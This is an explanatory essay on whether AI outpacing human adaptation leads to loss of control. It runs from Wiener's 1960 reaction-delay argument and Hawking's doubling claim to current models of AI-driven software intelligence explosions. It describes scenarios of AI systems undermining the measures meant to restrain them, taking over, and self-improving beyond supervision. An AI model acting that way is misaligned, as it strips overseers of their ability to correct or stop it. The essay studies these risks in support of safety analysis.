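# Do machines become harder to control when computing power grows faster than people adapt?

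## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Computing power doubles at short, regular intervals, while people and their institutions change slowly. If both trends continue, people will eventually lose the ability to supervise the machines they build.

Versions of this argument have circulated for most of the history of computing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), built his on the slowness of human reactions, and the physicist Stephen Hawking built his on the doubling itself, in an interview that Roger Highfield (2001) published in the *Daily Telegraph*. More recent versions put the growing abilities of AI systems where Hawking had put the speed of computers. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

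1. Computing power doubles on a fixed schedule.
2. More computing power makes machines more capable.
3. Human supervision improves much more slowly.
4. Control depends on the gap between what machines can do and what people can supervise.
5. Once the gap is wide enough, people cannot prevent or undo serious harm.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends writing out speculative arguments as premises in this way, because an opponent then has to choose a premise to deny and accept what follows from denying it. Someone who thinks chips have stopped improving on schedule would deny the fixed doubling, and someone who expects supervisors to get powerful tools of their own would deny that supervision must lag. Someone who thinks slow supervisors can control fast machines with good safeguards would deny that control depends on the gap. The conclusion can still hold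 if a premise fails. For example, if chips stalled while AI kept improving through better methods, the argument could be restated in terms of AI capability instead of chips.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling time T is the time a growing quantity takes to double. After t years, the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), where t/T is the number of doublings in that period.

A quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles about 6.7 times in ten years and grows about 100-fold. If it doubles every 24 months, it doubles five times and grows 32-fold. A half-year difference in the doubling time T therefore makes a threefold difference after ten years and a tenfold difference after twenty (roughly 10,000-fold growth against 1,000-fold).

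People often confuse two figures from the chip industry. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 18-month figure comes from David House, an Intel executive, who estimated in 1975 how quickly chip performance, rather than transistor count, would double.

The formula holds only while the growth rate stays constant. Doubling every 24 months means growing by 41% a year, and doubling every 18 months means 59%. If the yearly rate falls, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and anyone who keeps using the old T will overestimate future growth.

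The growth rate of computing power can also rise. Chalmers describes an extreme case, the "speed explosion". He traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling time keeps halving instead of staying fixed. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics rules this out, but he sees no reason to think that the physical limits are anywhere near human performance.

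The argument must also account for how slowly people adapt. A quantity that doubles on a fixed schedule will eventually outgrow anything that increases by a fixed amount each year, however large the head start. An inspectorate with 100 inspectors that added ten a year would double in a decade, while a quantity that doubled every two years would grow 32-fold. These growth factors are not enough to determine whether the inspectors could cope, because inspectors and arithmetic operations have no common unit. The five steps therefore also need a claim about supervision and another about control.

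### The basic terms

*Computing power* is the number of arithmetic operations that a machine, or a stock of machines, can do per second. A figure for it is ambiguous unless it specifies per chip, per dollar or in total. A family that replaces an old laptop with a faster one has more computing power per chip. If the new laptop cost the same as the old one after inflation, the family has also gained in *price-performance*, the computing power that a dollar buys. If the family instead buys a second copy of the old laptop, its total computing power doubles but its computing power per chip stays the same.

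*Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. It is roughly computing power multiplied by training time, so a developer can raise it by using faster chips, using more of them or running them for longer. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better methods.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, includes in its definition how competently the system does it and under what conditions. Computing power can increase without any gain in capability. For example, a spelling checker moved to a computer ten times as fast finishes sooner but catches the same mistakes. One measure of capability is the *task horizon*, the length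 of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The system may need only minutes, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the system's speed.

*Supervision* is people's ability to notice, understand and correct what a machine does in time to matter. A lifeguard supervises a pool only if she can see the swimmers, tell drowning from horseplay, and reach anyone in trouble. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar requirements for a person who reviews an AI system's decisions: good enough information to judge by, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in, and a practical way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes a formality, so a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's actions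 before it carries them out, may supervise very little. Supervision does not require people to look at everything. It can also include automatic checks and limits on what a machine may do without permission, as the same paper allows, as long as people can still step in where it matters.

The *reaction delay* is the time between a machine starting to go wrong and a human effectively correcting it. At a pool, it runs from when a swimmer gets into difficulty to when the lifeguard has hold of him. Whether thirty seconds is quick enough depends on how long the swimmer has. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats control of the most advanced AI mainly as a question of who has authority over it. It makes the same point about institutions, arguing that authority and outside checks are useful only while intervention can still change the outcome.

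*Adaptation* is change in people's skills, tools, institutions and laws. It is distinct from biological evolution, although Hawking conflated the two. To adapt to road traffic, for example, governments brought in speed limits, carmakers fitted seat belts and cities organised ambulances. These measures match the three kinds of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024): avoiding dangerous uses of a technology, defending against the first harm when somebody does use it dangerously, and remedying the damage afterwards. Adaptation differs from restrictions on the machines themselves because it doesn't make the technology less capable.

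*Automated AI research* means the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The automation can range from a program that writes part of a researcher's code to one that chooses the experiments, runs them and decides what to build next.

*Loss of control* is a state in which AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. If people can still correct a system that acts against their wishes, they have not lost control of it.

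Definitions differ on how permanent a loss of control must be. Bengio and colleagues require that there be no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording could include a loss that people later repair. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions, found no consensus and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, and people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such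 as human extinction. The conclusion of the five-step argument, harm that people can neither prevent nor undo, is clearly more than a deviation.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for years and can't find the way home without it has suffered a small passive loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control.

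### Three meanings of "fast"

When people worry that machines are becoming too fast to control, they may have any of three things in mind.

People who make this argument may be referring to operating speed, which is how quickly a machine completes a given piece of work. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2023) expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At 250 times human speed, a machine would do a working year of 2,000 hours while its supervisor slept for eight hours.

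They may mean the rate of improvement, which is how quickly new machines surpass old ones. A doubling time measures this rate, which is independent of operating speed. A pocket calculator from 1990 still multiplies faster than its owner, though it has not improved since it was made. A program that works out bus timetables might produce better ones with every monthly release and still take all night to run.

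Or they may mean better thinking, where a machine solves problems that a poorer thinker would not solve in any amount of time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at high speed and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than a sped-up human one. He gave the example of a dog's mind run very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight. Chalmers makes the same distinction when he stipulates that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence.

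Running many copies of a program complicates this a little. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists "collective" superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects together handle work that can be divided into parts, alongside the speed and quality kinds. A thousand copies of a program, each working at one person's pace, are not fast in any one of the three senses. Together they still produce more than one supervisor can read, so the effect on her is much like that of high operating speed. More total computing power can run such copies even if no single chip gets faster.

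Each kind of speed makes supervision harder in a different way. A machine that operates faster leaves its supervisor less time to react. Faster improvement leaves people less time to adapt, so a rule or a training course may describe last year's machine. A machine that thinks better is harder to understand, and its supervisor may fail to follow it even with unlimited time. The five-step argument begins with the rate of improvement, because that is what doubles. But the harm in its last step may come from any of the three, and a writer who switches between them without saying so can make the argument seem to need fewer steps than it does.

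### Who holds which view

Opinion falls into three main camps. Some hold that speed and growth by themselves defeat supervision. Wiener and Hawking are the classic names, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) continue the argument about operating speed, because people struggle to monitor in real time systems that act faster than they can react. Others think the danger comes from AI improving AI, not from chips. The statistician I. J. Good gave this view its standard form in 1965, when he reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers defends a version of Good's reasoning and argued in 2010 that the bottleneck on the way to AI was software, not hardware. Today the research organisation Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,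 wants governments to start preparing before such an explosion begins. Vinge belongs partly to both camps, since he expected better hardware to produce the first superhuman machines and those machines to cause runaway progress. A third group denies that either faster chips or self-improving AI threatens control by itself. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI specialist's reply to Hawking, rejects the prospect of machines taking over. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first.

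## The original case: Wiener on reaction time, Hawking on doubling

Norbert Wiener and Stephen Hawking both warned that people could lose control of the machines they build. Wiener worried about how fast machines operate, while Hawking, some forty years later, worried about how fast they improve, which he compared with the pace of human genetic change. Wiener's argument needs fewer assumptions, and it survives an objection that defeats Hawking's comparison.

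### Wiener: criticism that comes too late

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave his argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it in May 1960. He began by entirely rejecting an opinion he thought most people held, that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody has not put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

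Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But machines already acted much faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so a machine might finish its work long before anyone understood how it was doing it. Even valid criticism of the result would then come too late to help. He concluded that, to avoid disasters, human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance.

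He gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver can see the danger and stop. If she needs one second to react, the car travels 10 metres before she touches the brake when it is going 36 kilometres an hour, and 30 metres when it is going 108. Only the speed differs, since the driver is equally alert in both cases and the car has no intelligence.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on machines being smarter than people, as Wiener himself said, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time. It doesn't depend on a doubling time either. If computers had stopped improving in 1960, it would still have applied to every machine that was already too fast for its operator. The rate of improvement matters only because Wiener said understanding must develop *pari passu* with performance, so it has to rise faster if performance does, though he gave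 no figure for either rate.

Wiener did discuss one machine that improved. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored positions by adding up features such as the number of pieces on each side, each multiplied by a weight, and it adjusted the weights based on its own play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such a program could beat the man who wrote it. Samuel gave a lower figure, 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

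Wiener said that these programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The phrase is strong, since Samuel could switch the computer off whenever he liked, but he could no longer predict its play well enough to beat it. Wiener thought losing this ability mattered outside games too, because a designer who can't follow how a machine reaches its conclusions will struggle to foresee harm in time to prevent it.

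An off switch doesn't solve the problem if nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

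The bottle factory disaster unfolds slowly. If the factory makes 10,000 unwanted bottles a day, the owner has 70,000 after a week and about 1.8 million after six months. He could have caught the problem early by visiting the warehouse every Friday. Reaction delay therefore includes both the time news takes to reach a person and the time the person takes to act on it. Better reporting can shorten the wait for news even if people act no faster.

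The factory also did exactly what its owner had asked. Wiener's article is famous for the advice he drew from such cases, that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats this as an early version of the problem of giving AI systems the right values, but its quotation of the sentence omits the words about time. In the *Science* text, people cannot interfere because the action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to step in before it is over. They must therefore rely on choosing the right purpose because correction would come too late. A slightly wrong purpose is tolerable at first if people can correct the machine in time.

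Wiener's gravest example combined both problems. He thought armies would likely use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games because it couldn't train on real nuclear wars. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. Others soon worried about timing too. According to Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them.

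### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

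Samuel meant both options to sound absurd, but some people in his field would have disagreed. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Most of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on this dispute about human will.

Samuel's reply weakens Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master, because a checkers program, unlike a slave, has no wishes of its own. But Wiener's argument about delay doesn't depend on machines having wishes, since his examples were a car and a bottle factory. Samuel also supplied evidence for the delay. He told Burck that his program beat him by its memory, accuracy and speed, which allowed it to do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. A supervisor who had to check that analysis would be in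 the position Wiener described.

Samuel's claim about aims is harder to judge, but his own program is a good test of it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated August 1963), Wiener conceded that in one sense the designer builds in everything the machine does. But he argued that the designer need not have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen his program's habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

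Samuel's 1959 paper supports both men. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. The program learned from play how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad to have. But Samuel did specify by hand that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he reversed that sign, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away. So the aim does come from the programmer, as Samuel said, but one wrong sign is enough to produce a machine that gets steadily better at the wrong thing without needing a will of its own.

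Sixty years later, researchers at OpenAI made this slip. They were training a language model with a reward, a numerical score that was higher for text people preferred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that one of them introduced a bug while reorganising the code, which flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model close to natural language, and the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished.

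Samuel could have called this one of his infrequent malfunctions, although the computer ran the code as written. The timing fits Wiener better, because nobody was watching while the model trained and the researchers found the mistake only after training had ended. They could easily correct the sign and train again, and someone looking at samples during the night would probably have caught the mistake sooner.

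Samuel developed a deeper reply in the interview with Burck. He argued that people need a higher order of understanding than a machine's own to make it intelligent, so they will understand more as they build better machines, and their control will grow with their understanding. Samuel therefore thought that understanding was bound to keep pace with performance, as Wiener said it must.

For the programs that Samuel wrote, this was a reasonable view. His 1959 paper describes two routes to a learning machine. A researcher could train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, or carefully design a program to learn specific things. Samuel chose the designed program because he thought practical networks were a long way off. Five years later he still thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same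 night.

Today's language models descend from the networks Samuel set aside. Their developers choose the design, the data and the training method, and training then sets billions of weights that nobody has written or read. Developers do learn things about the finished network by studying it, but this is extra work that they can postpone or skip. Samuel's deeper reply depended on builders understanding the machines they build, which is no longer guaranteed.

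Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also admitted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, and thought Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen the latest chips.

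### Hawking: 18 months against 18 years

Hawking added a doubling time to the argument. In September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* published an interview asking him whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race was more likely to succeed mankind. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) gives his answer in the original English. He said genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, because one has to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code. "By contrast," he said, "computers double their speed and memories every 18 months." He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He said there was an urgent need to connect brains directly to computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. He gave Highfield the same answer,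 almost word for word, the following month.

Some newspapers misreported Hawking's remarks. According to Walsh (2001), *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, in the *Observer*, Hawking had said that computers double their performance "every month". *Hawking* (Carrell, 2001), published in the *Independent* the same day, gives the correct figure of 18 months, as does IT World Canada. Several papers also presented genetic engineering as his main recommendation. Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for his original words and published a correction, blaming the translation from English into German and back. She explained that Hawking had recommended brain connections, with genetic engineering as a longer-term measure.

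The misprint changes the arithmetic enormously. Here is how much a quantity grows in the 18 years that Hawking allowed for a genetic change to show:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One month (the *Observer*'s misprint) | 216 | about 10^65-fold |
| 18 months (Hawking's figure) | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| Two years (the usual figure for transistors on a chip) | 9 | 512-fold |

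At the *Observer*'s rate, computers would improve as much in one year as they would in 18 years at Hawking's rate. Hawking offered no evidence that computing power doubled every 18 months.

Hawking's two figures also measure different things. The 18 months is a doubling time, and the 18 years is a waiting time, roughly how long a child takes to grow up. He didn't say how much better the engineered child would be, but that omission matters little. Even if each generation had twice the ability of the one before, which is a very generous assumption, people would improve twofold while computers improved 4,096-fold. The more serious omission is that he didn't explain how doubling speed and memory would lead computers to "develop intelligence".

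The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied within days, working from the press reports. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating but called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". He expected machines to pass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Better genes would still produce a brain made of neurons, and he estimated that electronic circuits ran at 100 million times the speed of the connections between neurons. Walsh reported a similar objection from Sue Mayer of the policy group GeneWatch, who thought it naive to expect genetic engineering to keep people ahead of computers.

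Kurzweil had long recommended connecting brains to computers through nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. But he thought even this would let people keep pace only until about the middle of the century, and that a combined mind would eventually be almost entirely non-biological. That makes the remedy doubtful as a means of control, because if nearly all the thinking happens in the machine part, the slow biological part has the same trouble supervising it as before, but within one mind. This didn't worry Kurzweil, who regarded intelligent machines as the next step of human civilisation and did not share Hawking's wish to avoid them.

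In 2014, in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, Hawking repeated the 18 years and the 18 months, now citing Moore's law by name, and added that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. He gave the BBC a different argument, recorded in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, that AI would "take off on its own", redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and could end the human race. In 2001 he had described computers that improve on a fixed schedule, but now he described machines that improve themselves, much as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. His argument about humans stayed the same. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking, quotes him contrasting this self-redesign, too, with slow biological evolution.

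Kurzweil answered Hawking again in *Time* with *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, which pointed out that AI would not be the first threat to humanity's existence. Hawking was still working on his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, when he died. According to a 2018 review in the New York Journal of Books, one of the questions he takes up in it is whether artificial intelligence will outsmart us.

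### Why genes are the wrong clock

People keep up with machines by learning, building tools, training each other and setting up institutions, all of which can change many times while a child grows up. They don't keep up by evolving. Wiener had already distinguished, in *God and Golem*, between what an individual learns in a lifetime and the "learning" of a species through natural selection.

Samuel's contest with his checkers program shows the difference, because he caught up for a time by studying and didn't have to wait 18 years. According to Wiener, who repeated the story in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), Samuel was no expert at first, and the program beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. He then took some instruction, practised and began to win again. His advantage may not have lasted, since Burck wrote later that year that the program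 "now consistently beats him". Still, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported that even a much improved version could not outplay the masters.

Hawking himself was an even better example. At the event where he gave his 2014 warning, Hawking, who was 72 and had motor neurone disease, demonstrated a new communication system from Intel and the British company SwiftKey. It predicted his next words from statistical patterns in text, and the Financial Times reported that it let him speak and write twice as fast as before.

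Engineers kept doubling computing power even though their genes were much the same as their grandparents'. If computers really did become 4,096 times better in 18 years, people learned how to improve them that much in the same period. Slow evolution didn't prevent this, so it can't be what holds supervision back. The chip example doesn't prove that people can improve supervision equally fast, because chipmakers had enormous budgets and a clear target.

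Without the 18 years, no single number describes how fast people adapt. A person can practise a skill in weeks, a company can install new software in months, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. Hawking's 18-month doubling time falls in the middle of that range, so whether people fall behind depends on which kind of adaptation a particular machine requires. U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether man was changing his environment beyond his capacity to adjust to it, and he called that "the $64 question" and left it open.

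The best reply to the objection is that tools help people adapt but leave their reaction time and attention much as they are. A driver who buys a faster car with better brakes still needs a second to react. Hawking's software saved him effort by guessing words, but he still had to read the guesses and pick one. Biology does matter in this narrower sense, because the human part of supervision is about as fast as it was in 1960, while the machine part has sped up enormously.

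Attention is limited in the same way. Suppose a reviewer can read 1,000 decisions a month, and a computer at first makes only that many. If its output grows 4,096-fold, she can read only one decision in 4,096. She can still learn a lot from a random sample. If 5% of the decisions are faulty, a sample of 100 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one faulty decision, whether it is drawn from a thousand decisions or four million. But if only one of the four million is catastrophic, she will almost certainly miss it.

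People usually get round these limits by handing the fast part of the job to another device. An automatic brake acts before the driver can, and a sensor in the warehouse could stop the bottle line when the shelves are full. Somebody still has to decide in advance what the device should do, and the decision has to be right because nobody will have time to correct it. This is easy for a warehouse, where the owner can set a limit and test the sensor. It is much harder for the learning machine that Wiener feared, which would decide when to start a nuclear war. He told his interviewer that "there are no experts in atomic war", so the machine's designers could not know from experience what a good decision looks like.

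## The present case: capability doubles, and AI helps to build its successors

By 2014, Hawking had added a fear of AI that redesigns itself to his argument about faster chips, and many who defend the argument today share that fear. In their version, what doubles is capability, which rises with better software as well as better chips. AI systems now help improve that software.

The core of this view is I. J. Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, would also surpass them at designing machines. The machine it designed would be an even better designer. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) list Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and several others as expecting AI systems to speed up technology by designing their successors.

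Good thought this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Wiener had wanted human understanding to keep up with the machine, but Good expected people to depend on the machine to explain how to control it, and it's not obvious how they would check that explanation.

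Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast or how far the chain of machines would improve. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this chain designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and most later work on the subject is about whether they would.

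### When software is the last missing piece

In 2010, many people still expected progress in chips to determine when advanced AI would arrive. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a common argument of this kind, which held that computers with more processing power than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that somebody would write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

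The second step is the weak one, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the pair's talk, notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The two researchers suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which don't always come faster when more people work on the problem. Ten thousand researchers working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand working for ten, because they have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

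Shulman and Sandberg drew an alarming conclusion from this. If chips are the last missing piece, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so at first the explosion can go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the last missing piece, chips will have kept improving during the wait, and the builders will have far more computing power than they need, a surplus called a "hardware overhang".

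Suppose that in 2030 a computer able to run one human-level AI costs $10 million, but nobody knows how to write the program until 2050. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, $10 million will then buy enough to run 1,024 copies. The builders could also run fewer copies at higher speed, since, as Salamon (2011) pointed out, a program, unlike a brain, can be moved to faster hardware.

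Slow progress in software therefore makes the transition later but more abrupt. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. He worried that a breakthrough after years of disappointment would catch most societies unprepared and leave little time to make the AI docile.

AI has not developed quite as either scenario supposed. Software and computing power grew together, with no decades-long wait for a single insight. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies have the beginnings of an overhang. It estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write). In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working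 day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Their estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which can't yet do the whole job. If expert systems cost a hundred times as much, the 20 million would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies now employ.

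### How the software feedback loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out what such a workforce could do in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that the stock of chips stays fixed, so that any acceleration has to come from software. They also assumed that AI systems can do all of the research. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The AI researchers find improvements that double the efficiency of AI software.
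2. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next doubling.
4. The next doubling is harder to find, because the easiest ideas have gone.

Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling also doubles the workforce. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the second takes six months and the third takes three. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, the larger workforce exactly offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. The table gives the total time in months under each assumption.

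| Growth in software efficiency | Same work for each doubling | Twice the work each time | Three times the work each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4-fold | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 8-fold | 21 | 36 | 57 |
| 16-fold | 22.5 | 48 | 97.5 |
| 1,024-fold | just under 24 | 120 | about 1,360 |

A thousandfold improvement takes two years in the first case, ten years in the second and more than a century in the third. For the first 12 months, nobody could tell from the software's progress which case applied.

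In the first case, the doubling times of 12, 6, 3 months and so on never add up to more than 24 months, however many there are. This is the same kind of series as in the speed explosion, but here the chips never improve. Only the middle column has a fixed doubling time, as in Moore's law.

People often confuse these two kinds of growth. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, uses the word "exponential" for a scenario from Nick Bostrom in which intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite a few days later. If the doubling time stayed at 7.5 months, intelligence would grow only about fivefold in 18 months and would never become infinite, so the doubling time in Bostrom's scenario must shrink.

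Chan and colleagues write the loop as an equation. If A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of the software is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the doubling time stays fixed, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. In the table's right-hand column, r is about 0.6.

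The dispute about a software explosion is largely about this number. Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). Using averages from that work, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

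These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill describe the data in this field as flawed, and they estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers. Computing power was growing quickly in the years the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have needed more chips, which would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made to a model after its main training, which would make r look too low.

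The calculation also can't hold for long. If every doubling took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Nobody knows how much progress would occur before that happens.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that models like Eth and Davidson's treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Taken literally, such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this implausible and instead tracks two quantities, efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already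 perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

An explosion then requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the company gets an enormous AI workforce that has to wait for people to finish the tasks it can't do. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. Each has its own r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. A software explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the main unknown. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

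Even this result leaves out some obstacles, because the model does not include the computing power needed to run experiments and train new systems. It is still more informative than a bare claim that AI will improve itself, because it shows which measurement would help most in settling the question.

### Why software feedback is quicker than hardware feedback

AI can also help to improve chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. All three could run at once, but they take very different amounts of time.

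Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system back to work on research almost immediately. If its AI researchers find a way to halve the cost of running themselves, it can install the new code on the chips it already owns. Hardware improvements take years, because a better chip has to be manufactured and increasing production may require a new factory. If a software loop takes three months and a hardware loop takes three years, the software loop can run 12 times in the time the hardware loop runs once.

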